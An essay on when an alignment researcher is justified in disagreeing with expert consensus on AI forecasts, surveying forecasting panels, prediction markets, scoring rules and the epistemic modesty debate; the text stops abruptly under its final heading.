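# When an Alignment Researcher Should Believe They Have an Edge over Field Consensus

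## What it means to know better than a field

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems, including ones more capable than any that exist yet, pursue the aims their developers intend and stay under human control. Alignment researchers sometimes disagree with most of their colleagues about when a capability will arrive, how dangerous it will be, or which line of research is worth years of effort. Both the study of forecasting and the philosophy of disagreement bear on when a researcher in that position should trust their own view.

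In late summer 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven open questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute picked in 2000 as the most important in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert answered 10%. Suppose an alignment researcher had answered 40%. The researcher might know something the panel did not, or might have made a mistake that the panel avoided. It matters which figure is more accurate, because AI that can do original mathematics by 2027 might do original AI research soon afterwards.

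In many sciences, an experiment could settle whether a researcher or the field is right. Alignment researchers often have to rely on judgment instead, because feedback comes slowly, the field has few settled results, and many of its claims concern systems that nobody has built. Extrapolating from present systems is of limited help. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how models' ability to add large numbers improved suddenly when people prompted them to work step by step, rather than gradually as the models grew. Researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

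### The terms

A consensus is the central estimate and the spread of opinion in a named group on a stated question. The 10% came from 277 experts on the panel (LEAP), according to *Wave 2* (2025), the institute's own report on that round of the survey. The middle half of them gave answers between 3% and 20%, and one in ten gave 44.5% or more. So a researcher at 40% was well above three quarters of the panel but still below the top tenth. The consensus also depends on which group is asked. The heads of the leading AI companies were predicting human-level or superhuman AI by dates between 2026 and 2029, which most of the panel did not expect.

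An edge is a reason to expect one's own estimate to be more accurate than the consensus on a given question, so merely having a different estimate does not count. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster (a person selected for high measured accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments), describes two possible edges on the mathematics question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The first was that he had read the prize rules. The Clay Institute does not recognise a solution until at least two years after publication, so a "yes" by the end of 2027 required somebody to publish by the end of 2025, and Mayland gave that 2%. For 2030 he was instead above the experts' median, at 40% compared with about 20%. His main reason was a remark in January 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that a solution might be a year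 and a half away. Mayland suspected that other forecasters had given the remark too little weight, which was his second possible edge.

The prize rules are the better reason, because anyone can check them and they bear directly on the answer. The remark is only as reliable as Hassabis's word on his own company's progress, and Mayland admitted that he was now forecasting whether a chief executive was a serious person. Mayland was also below the field on one date and above it on another. An edge is specific to a question, so a person can have one on a 2027 forecast and none on a 2040 forecast.

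An outside view is an estimate built from how similar cases have turned out. Many of the panelists who gave low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the prize began. That rate gives about a 9% chance of a solution, with or without AI, in a window of a little over two years. But Mayland objected to counting from 2000, since the problems are on average about a century old, and one solution in a hundred years gives nearer 2%. The estimate depends heavily on which comparison the forecaster chooses.

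An inside view is an estimate based on the details and causal workings of the case at hand, and it need not be bold. Panelists who gave high forecasts took an inside view when they argued that mathematical answers can be checked, which makes it easy to reward a model for correct ones in training. A mathematician on the same panel also took an inside view when he or she thought that current models recombine known techniques and lack the deep creativity the prize problems demand.

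Now suppose the researcher's 40% came from reading papers and trying out the models, before any sight of the survey. It is then an impression: what one would believe from one's own reading of the evidence, before counting other people's opinions. Aird (2021), in *Independent impressions*, draws the line carefully. An impression may take in other people's reasons, so far as one knows them, but not the bare fact that they hold the view. If the researcher then learns of the panel's 10% and comes down to 25%, the 25% is an all-things-considered belief, meaning what one believes after also counting other people's opinions as evidence. (The inside and outside views are a separate matter. Somebody who worked out the 9% alone, from the history of the prize, has an impression that rests on an outside view.)

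Aird feels free to report impressions in discussion, labelled as such, but makes decisions based on all-things-considered beliefs. The label matters because a group that mixes the two will count some opinions more than once. Lewis (2017) gives an example in *In defence of epistemic modesty*. Three equally able people consider a claim and, from their own readings of the evidence, judge it 80%, 40% and 40% likely, which averages to 53%. But the second person has already heard the first person's view, moved to 60%, and announces only that figure. Averaging the announced figures gives 60%, because the first person's opinion is now counted one and a half times.

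Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives 10% to each of twenty AI milestones is well calibrated if about two of them happen. A whole group can err in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that both superforecasters and AI experts had underestimated progress over 18 months. A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing rather little. The one who said 10% twenty times may have had no idea which two milestones would arrive, and a colleague who gave 90% to those two and 2% to the rest would have been far more useful.

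### Scoring a forecast

The logarithmic score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. A forecaster who gave an event probability p scores ln p if it happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not. Scores are at most zero, and higher is better.

If the event happens, the researcher at 40% scores ln 0.4, or −0.92, and the field at 10% scores ln 0.1, or −2.30, so the researcher is ahead by about 1.4. If it does not happen, the scores are ln 0.6 = −0.51 and ln 0.9 = −0.11, and the researcher is behind by about 0.4. Over many disagreements with these same forecasts, the researcher scores better overall if more than about 23% of the events happen, since 0.23 × 1.4 is roughly 0.77 × 0.4. The researcher can therefore be wrong about the 40% and still have an edge, as long as the true rate is above about 23%.

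The score is suitable for settling arguments for two reasons. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating exactly what they believe, so they gain nothing by exaggerating or hiding a disagreement. The score also penalizes false certainty without limit, so a forecaster who gave zero probability to an event that then happened scores minus infinity, which no later success can offset.

The mathematics question also shows how much depends on wording. Klainerman (2026) recounts in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that OpenAI made public in September 2026 that its AI had solved one of the seven problems, Navier–Stokes. If the question is simply whether AI would solve one of them by 2027, the researcher, at 40%, did much better than the panel's median, though one success is thin evidence of skill. On Mayland's reading, the answer for 2027 is "no", because the Clay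 Institute cannot recognise the solution before September 2028. The field then scores −0.11, the researcher −0.51, and Mayland, at 2%, −0.02. A forecaster who wanted credit for understanding AI's mathematical ability needed a question about ability alone, and this one also depended on when the Clay Institute could recognise a solution.

### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about dissent often shift between three questions that can have different answers: whether the field is wrong, whether the researcher can tell, and whether the researcher should act on it.

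The field can be wrong whether or not anyone can tell. If the right figure was 80%, the panel's 10% was a bad estimate, and so was the researcher's 40%. Whether the researcher can tell that the field is wrong depends on what information they have, how well they have judged similar matters before, and whether they would have felt equally sure had the field been right. Whether they should act depends on what is at stake, what acting would require, and what else they could do. A researcher who fully accepts 10% may still spend the year preparing for the event if being unprepared would be a disaster. Another may be rightly sure of 40% and have no reason to change next month's experiment.

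*Inadequacy and Modesty* (Yudkowsky, 2017) illustrates the difference between knowing better than a field and being able to use that knowledge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on AI and decision theory, had written in a draft that Japan was a poor guide to growth in advanced economies because its central bank was creating too little money. Without defending the bank, a friend asked, "How do you claim to know this?", and listed other possible causes of a slump, including an ageing population and heavy regulation. Yudkowsky answered that he had followed economists whose earlier predictions had held up, and that the bank's governors stood to gain nothing personally from a better policy. Even if all of this was true, he could not use the knowledge, because investors had already allowed for the bad policy in share prices and only the bank could change it.

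In the other story, Yudkowsky's wife had severe seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns each winter, and the usual small lightbox had not helped her. He could find no published study of much brighter light, and he did not know whether doctors had overlooked it or had good reason to ignore it. A trial cost about $600, so he hung 130 LED bulbs in their home, and her symptoms mostly lifted in the first winter. One patient without a comparison group is weak evidence that medicine had missed a treatment, and Yudkowsky wrote that he would be moderately surprised if it worked reliably. Trying it was sensible whatever the result, because failure would have cost so little.

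Research choices are more like the light bulbs than the central bank, so it helps to separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about which work is worth doing. Dates, capabilities and the probability of catastrophe are matters of fact, even when nobody can check them yet. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected AI to outperform top professionals across mainly non-physical occupations in 2050, assuming it does so this century. Someone who predicts 2030 disagrees with that expert about a fact, and one of them will eventually prove closer.

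Two researchers can agree on the odds that each approach will work and still choose different ones. One may want to study the internal workings of neural networks, while the other wants to build monitors that catch misbehaviour from outside. Their choice depends on how many people already work on each approach, what each researcher is good at, and how much a success would be worth. An approach with a 10% chance of working may deserve more people if it has only three, and a researcher who joins it need not think that the field has the odds wrong. Lewis describes the same possibility for beliefs, where someone can build a case against the experts, think it probably mistaken, and still consider the effort worthwhile because one of the many people who try may find a better path.

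### Where the question came from

The question took its present form in the autumn of 2017, among bloggers and researchers concerned with AI risk and effective philanthropy, but its vocabulary is older. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Independent impression* (2022) traces the idea of an impression to a 2008 comment on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, in which Rolf Nelson complained that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before they factor in everyone else's. Hal Finney, a software developer who favoured following majority opinion by default, asked readers for a name, and Yudkowsky proposed "independent impression".

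On October 28, 2017, Yudkowsky posted the opening chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. One of its examples was alignment, which almost no academics worked on before 2015. He asked whether he should have concluded at the time that there was no useful work to do. Gregory Lewis, who was then researching catastrophic biological risks, published his defence of modesty the next day. A third writer, prompted by Yudkowsky's book, finished a post called *Epistemic modesty* (2017) before discovering that Lewis had made very similar points a few days earlier.

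Yudkowsky proposes inadequacy analysis, which means studying the incentives of the people who produce a consensus, working out where their errors would survive, and trusting one's own judgment more in those places. Lewis defends epistemic modesty, the position that one should set one's beliefs mainly by the opinions of peers and experts, counting one's own impression as one among them. Both treat stock prices as efficient, meaning that a given observer cannot predict their errors. Yudkowsky accepts short-term share prices as if they were his own beliefs, and Lewis opens with a mother whose family should talk her out of betting against Google's shares. They disagree about how much of the rest of the world resembles the stock market in this respect.

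Neither answer gives a researcher a number to replace 40%. To get one, the researcher first has to find out what the field believes, on exactly which question, and how accurate its past forecasts have been. The next step is to ask whether traders in a market or scientists in a research field would already have corrected the error. If the error could have survived, the researcher needs to name a source of advantage, test it, and look at how earlier dissenters with similar claims fared. The researcher can then use that evidence to weight their own view against the consensus, and after that decide what to work on.

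## Finding out what the field believes

A researcher can compare their view with the field's only if both answer the same question. For example, somebody who says that interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, "will not scale" might mean that nobody will ever fully explain a large model, that the work will cost too much to repeat for each new model, or that the tools will miss dangerous behaviour in the models where it matters most. Colleagues who agree with the sentence may therefore expect quite different things.

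### Writing the question

A forecasting question resolves when it receives a definite answer under criteria that somebody fixed in advance. If the worry is about missed dangers, the question could be:

> By 31 December 2028, will any research group publish a test in which auditors with interpretability tools correctly name the hidden aims of at least eight out of ten models, and auditors with the same time but no access to the models' internals name at most four? One team must train a hidden aim into each model, and each model must match the best public model of December 2026 on a benchmark that both sides choose beforehand.

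The date stops an optimist from answering "not yet" forever, and the benchmark means that success on small models doesn't count. The second group of auditors is included because a team might find the aim just by talking to the model.

The question still resolves "no" if nobody runs the test, which would be no evidence against interpretability. One remedy is to ask separately for the chance that somebody runs such a test and the chance of success if they do. A sceptic should also consider whether a "yes" would change their mind. If it wouldn't, the question doesn't test what they believe, and they need a different one.

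Even people who forecast for a living skip this step. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes predictions in his *State of AI Report* every autumn and grades them a year later. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, examines the nine predictions in the 2026 report, the last of which is just "AGI 2027". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, but Lee points out that the prediction comes with no definition to grade it by. Benaich graded two of the previous year's ten predictions as right, three as wrong and five as partly right, so half of them left room for argument.

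### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known figures come from large surveys of published researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey in which researchers forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The combined forecast for "full automation of labor", the point at which every occupation could be fully automated, reached 50% only in 2116.

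The two dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply can do every occupation too. Grace and colleagues asked when occupations would become automatable, which is a question about capability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, nevertheless treats the later date as one that requires economic deployment as well. Perhaps respondents answered the deployment question anyway, or the word "occupation" made them think of difficulties that the word "task" did not. A 2016 survey with 352 responses had already shown a gap, with medians of 45 years for one wording and 120 years for the other, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019).

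A researcher who expects such machines in 2060 is therefore forecasting a date 13 years later than the field's under the first wording and 56 years earlier under the second. The claim that "the field expects this by 2047" is incomplete without the definition used.

Smaller changes to a survey question can also affect the answers. Some surveys fix a probability and ask for the year, while others fix the year and ask for a probability. Sarma and colleagues report that framing effects can move the answer by ten to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. The effect can be far larger for rare events. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked people in 2023 for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times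 smaller. A researcher who disagrees with a surveyed probability of catastrophe should first check how the survey asked for it.

The other main distortion comes from who replies. Müller and Bostrom (2014), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, collected 170 answers and found a median of 2040 for machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. The mean was 2081, because a few very distant dates can raise a mean considerably but hardly affect a median. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, found that only 29 of the 170 respondents came from a list of the hundred most cited authors in AI, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI. The conference group was the most willing to take part and typically gave earlier dates. Grace and colleagues checked for this problem in their own survey and found that most groups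 had replied at similar rates.

Age is now the bigger weakness of the 2023 survey, which Sarma and colleagues still treated as the latest large one in early 2026. The even-odds date for high-level machine intelligence moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, but by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. The 2023 median may therefore be far from what the same people would answer today. Newer surveys do not always ask about dates. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports one in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That result does not show when they expect AGI, because someone could hold that opinion whether they expected it in 2028 or 2060.

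### Standing panels

A standing panel avoids some of these problems because the organisers choose the members and go back to them regularly. The Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP, the panel that produced the mathematics forecast, in June 2025. The institute surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Murphy and colleagues explain that most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing a year in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. That tournament was about geopolitics, so the superforecasters aren't necessarily good at forecasting AI.

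Surveying the same people twice helps distinguish changes of opinion from changes in who responded. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from nine months earlier about how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These revisions were modest, and 11% of participants lowered their answer by more than a full point.

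Even a carefully run panel can include a confusing question. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch post, reported the answers as the chance of the scenario itself. It said the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would outcompete any human software engineer and do years of research in days.

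The share of panelists expected to choose a scenario is easy to confuse with the scenario's probability. One expert might think there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that every panelist will choose "rapid", and that otherwise none will. This expert expects a share of 23%. Another might be certain that progress will be middling and that 23% of panelists will call it rapid anyway. This second expert also answers 23%, but gives almost no chance to a future that most people would call rapid. An average of such answers estimates a vote share, and nobody can calculate the scenario's probability from it.

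Readers of the post pointed this out, and by December 2025 the institute had corrected both the report and the post. One of the report's authors defended the design by saying that a later vote provides a basis for rewarding forecasters, which a broad scenario otherwise lacks. A second complaint was that even the "slow" scenario had AI handling about half of all freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots making coffee. A panelist who expected less than that could only pick "slow" as the nearest fit.

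The institute's spring 2026 question about AGI also relies on a future vote but avoids the ambiguity, because it asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert put the probability of such a vote at 80%. The 2050 date is conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100, as are the forecasts of a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

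People usually quote the 2050 date without its condition. Treated as one person's forecast, the figures give a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 25%), 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so AGI becomes more likely than not in the late 2050s.

### Prediction platforms and open surveys

On a prediction platform such as Metaculus, anyone can enter a forecast and revise it as news arrives, and the site combines the forecasts into a running estimate. In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if the event happens, and the price serves as the estimate. Both react faster than surveys. Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates for AGI in prediction markets now fall in the 2030s, and that the forecast time until AGI on Metaculus has fallen from about 50 years to about five.

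The headline on such a forecast is often broader than the question. Metaculus resolves its AGI questions by specific capability thresholds, some of them in robotics, and participants forecast those thresholds. A researcher who disagrees with the headline may have no objection to the forecast after reading the criteria. Participants are also self-selected, since people who find AI exciting or frightening are more likely to forecast it.

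Open surveys show how strong that selection can be. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that 73% of respondents to one such survey said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Grace and colleagues used the same definition in 2023, when the answer was 2047. Some of the 17-year difference must come from the later date of the survey, but much of it probably comes from who chose to take part. The definition is also not fully settled. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by a group that helps run the survey, describes the milestone as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, which leaves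 out physical work.

### People who work at the laboratories

Staff at AI companies work with advanced systems every day, so their expectations are of special interest. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Anthropic employees and US adults with mostly the same questions. It found that 91% of the employees and 39% of the adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the employees expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

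*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026) describes how the two samples differ. The company polled 1,334 employees from all its departments and did not weight the results, while a polling firm recruited 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted them to match the population. The adults could answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did, depending on the question. The analysts excluded those people, so the 39% corresponds to between 31% and 34% of all the adults asked. When the pollsters repeated the question in September, the 39% had risen to 44%, so public opinion may also be moving quickly.

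The gap has at least two explanations. The staff may know more about AI. The two groups largely agreed about what it can do now, but 59% of staff said that AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the adults who use AI at work. People who expect a great deal from AI are also more likely to apply to an AI company, and once they work there, their careers and probably some of their money depend on its success. The survey cannot separate these influences. It is good evidence of what Anthropic's staff expect, but not of what AI researchers in general expect, because it covers one company and includes every department.

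### AI forecasting systems

None of these groups is likely to have answered the question about hidden aims, but an AI system can answer it in minutes. A typical system searches for relevant reports, drafts several forecasts and combines them into one probability. The researcher can compare this outside estimate with their own, and can ask again with different wordings. If the system gives 30% to "yes" and, in a fresh session, 50% to "no", the two don't add up to 100%, so either one of the wordings is distorting the answer or the system's estimates are unstable.

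Asking one model ten times is much less informative than asking ten independent people, because the runs share the same training and mostly the same search results. The model has no access to unpublished experiments, and its estimate may shift towards the researcher's own figure if they mention that figure first.

Asking a model what it expects is different from asking it to guess what experts believe. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) tested something close to the second for the Pew Research Center, using AI "digital twins" in place of survey respondents. The simulated surveys estimated US public opinion poorly, especially among groups such as Republicans and Black adults. AI researchers are a much smaller group than either, so a simulated poll of them deserves little trust until someone checks it against a real one.

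### Several consensuses, and the loudest voices

AGI forecasts depend so much on who is asked and how the question is worded that there is no single consensus date. The AI Futures Project, known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, gets particular attention. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all six authors forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By then, roughly, a company would rather depend on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI.

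| Source | Who answered | What has to happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation can be fully automated | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AI beats top professionals at non-physical work, if it does so this century | 2050 |
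| Forecasting Research Institute | LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| Epoch AI | Volunteers in an open survey | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Six authors, November 2026 | AI researchers alone are worth more than the best human team | 2027 |

No group makes the boldest forecasts on every question. In the same LEAP round, superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts' median was 2030 and the public's was 2037. But superforecasters expected AI to affect society slightly less by 2040 than the experts did. A researcher who claims to disagree with "forecasters" or "experts" has to specify which group and which question.

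The 2027 forecast is probably the one that an alignment researcher hears most about. People who expect upheaval within a year or two have a strong reason to publish quickly, as Lifland and colleagues said they were doing, while somebody who expects AGI around 2050 has no urgent news. Reading what people post therefore gives a picture of one end of the distribution. Part of the gap may also reflect newer evidence, since Lifland and colleagues were responding to an estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which the LEAP panel had not seen in the spring. (Being loud does not make a forecast wrong, either: Todd found that AI company leaders had recently been only a little too optimistic.)

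Experts misjudge their own colleagues too. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people how likely it was that computer systems capable of subjective experience would exist by 2040. They also asked each person to guess the median answer in their own area of expertise. The specialists in AI research and policy guessed 32% on average, but their actual median was 50%. The seven professional forecasters guessed 30%, but their median was 15%. Philosophers and scientists guessed 33%, close to their actual median of 35%.

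The guesses in these three groups were almost identical, although the real medians ranged from 15% to 50%. Participants seem to have had a rough idea of what people in general thought but little idea of how their own group differed. Caviola and Saad suggest other explanations, including social pressure against voicing early dates and a sample skewed toward people who take digital minds seriously. The sample included only 18 AI specialists, so the size of the error is uncertain.

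Other evidence suggests that people can sometimes judge their own group's views well. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed larger groups of AI researchers and US adults about the same kind of system. The median year for even odds of such a system was 2050 in both groups, and each group guessed its own answer almost exactly. But both guessed too early for the other group, with the researchers' median guess for the public at 2040 and the public's for the researchers at 2035. A researcher who has only a feeling about what "the field" thinks should look for a figure.

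### Why the spread matters

How unusual an estimate is depends on the spread of the other answers as well as its distance from the median. On the mathematics question, some experts on the panel gave answers similar to the researcher's 40%. If all 277 experts had answered between 8% and 12%, the researcher would have disagreed with every one of them and needed a much better reason for the same estimate.

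A survey can report two easily confused kinds of spread. The 3% to 20% range on the mathematics question shows how much experts disagree with each other. In the AGI forecast, 2039 and 2065 reflect the median expert's own uncertainty about the date. A researcher who thinks AGI will probably arrive by 2039 disagrees with that expert, but the expert already considers arrival by then quite possible.

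Sometimes the median is an opinion that hardly anyone holds. When Caviola and Saad asked whether digital minds would arrive before AGI, the median answer was 27.5%. The largest group of answers was at or near zero, and another was around 50%. Agreeing with the median would mean disagreeing with both groups. People can also disagree widely without muddled definitions or missing information. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI.

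For the question about hidden aims, the researcher would probably have to run a small poll. They could send the exact wording to 15 people who work on interpretability and 15 alignment researchers who do not, and ask for private answers before any discussion. They should keep the two groups separate, since people who work on interpretability know more about it but also have other reasons to believe in it. Before opening the replies, the researcher should write down the median they expect, to check how well they understand the field's views. Suppose the median probability of success, if somebody runs the test, is 30%, and the middle half of the answers runs from 10% to 55%. A sceptic at 2% would then have a large disagreement to justify, but one at 15% would be within the ordinary range of opinion.

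## How accurate the field's AI forecasts have been

A poll of 30 colleagues would show the interpretability sceptic what other researchers expect, but not how often such researchers' forecasts are right. Measuring that requires dated forecasts old enough to compare with what happened.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, ran one of the first useful tests of AI forecasts. In 2021 he organised a contest in which forecasters predicted the best scores on several benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, for each of the next four years. For June 2022 they expected about 13% on MATH, a collection of competition problems for secondary-school students, and the best model reached about 50%. They also underestimated the best score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, though by less. Progress was slower than they expected on only one benchmark, which measured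 how well image classifiers withstand deliberate attempts to fool them. Later forecasters also underestimated how well AI would do at mathematics.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-month tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

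By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what then happened on four AI questions:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
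| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters gave these outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. The superforecasters put three of the four below 10%, but these mistakes were hardly independent, since all three came from underestimating how fast language models would improve.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, although the experts look more accurate in this table. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

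Green technology probably helps to explain this. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, the median expert expected $3.50, and the true figure was $7.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made them less accurate about AI and more accurate about green technology. A group's overall record can therefore hide a consistent bias on the one subject a researcher cares about.

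In the same tournament, taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is roughly the gap between a middling participant and one who beats five out of six of the others. So a researcher has to be more accurate to beat a survey's median than to beat the typical person who answered it.

Individual forecasters, on average, did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Even the median forecast showed only weak signs of beating the first rule and none of beating the second. This is partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. On the MATH benchmark, predicting no change would have been a terrible forecast. A trend line takes ten minutes to draw, and researchers who have not compared their forecast with one do not know whether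 their insight makes the forecast more accurate.

The organisers had also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on existential risk deserve more trust, but accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about the various risks by 2100. People who thought AI might well destroy humanity were neither clearly better nor clearly worse at near-term forecasting than people who dismissed the idea. The test was fairly weak, because 38 questions measure a person's skill only roughly, which could hide a modest link. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability of that at 1% and the experts at 9%.

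### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Perhaps people who follow AI closely would have done better. The open survey whose respondents mostly expected human-level machines within 15 years offers some evidence, because it also asked for forecasts about the end of 2025. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, recruited most of the 421 forecasters through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

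| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems, where 1 is a human expert's score | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
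| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, and one was too high. Epoch AI judged the forecasters mostly right about benchmarks, except for Cybench. That judgment is a little generous, since a later correction raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%. The RE-Bench result comes from a single model on five of the seven tasks, so a stronger model might have scored even higher. The FrontierMath forecast was also less bold than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 soon raised the score from 2% to 24%.

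Forecasters' written explanations help show what went wrong on Cybench. Some did not extrapolate the existing trend, saying the test looked hard. Many also thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, since a model that wins hacking competitions invites scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, where the median forecast was too high, forecasters argued that companies were training their models for that specific test and that scores usually climb quickly to the ceiling once they start to rise. Both claims were reasonable, and Epoch AI found no good explanation for why scores stopped near 81%.

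The survey then asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave 60% for a higher rating on cybersecurity, 65% on models acting autonomously, and 30% on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. Under the logarithmic score these forecasts average −0.72, slightly worse than the −0.69 of somebody who answered 50% every time. (OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before anyone could grade it.)

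Forecasters' most instructive mistake was about weapons. Many doubted that a model could invent a truly new threat, and as far as Epoch AI's reviewer knew, they were right. But OpenAI's criteria also covered a model that gave someone with basic training enough help to create a known kind of threat, and forecasters had not expected that. Epoch AI mentions a separate study in which superforecasters and biology experts made the same mistake. However, these questions are not a clean test of what people believed about the danger, because forecasting a company's rating partly means forecasting whether the company will be willing to announce bad news.

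The largest error was in forecasting the three companies' total annualised revenue, which is what they would earn in a year at their current rate. The actual total was $30.4 billion, almost twice the median forecast. This was partly because the survey gave forecasters an old starting figure for OpenAI, but accurate data would still have led to a large underestimate. Many forecasters expected revenue to follow the familiar trend and double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the true starting total of about $6.4 billion. Revenue grew about 4.8 times in a year.

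Forecasters made the opposite error about public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the true share. Some who gave much higher figures expected job losses and safety worries to cause a surge of attention that did not come in 2025.

Longer-run beliefs again made little difference to accuracy. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave bolder benchmark forecasts than the rest but scored only slightly worse, by a margin that could be chance. Some individuals may have real skill, since Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third and Peter Wildeford, a forecaster with a strong record, came 14th.

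### The Millennium Prize forecast

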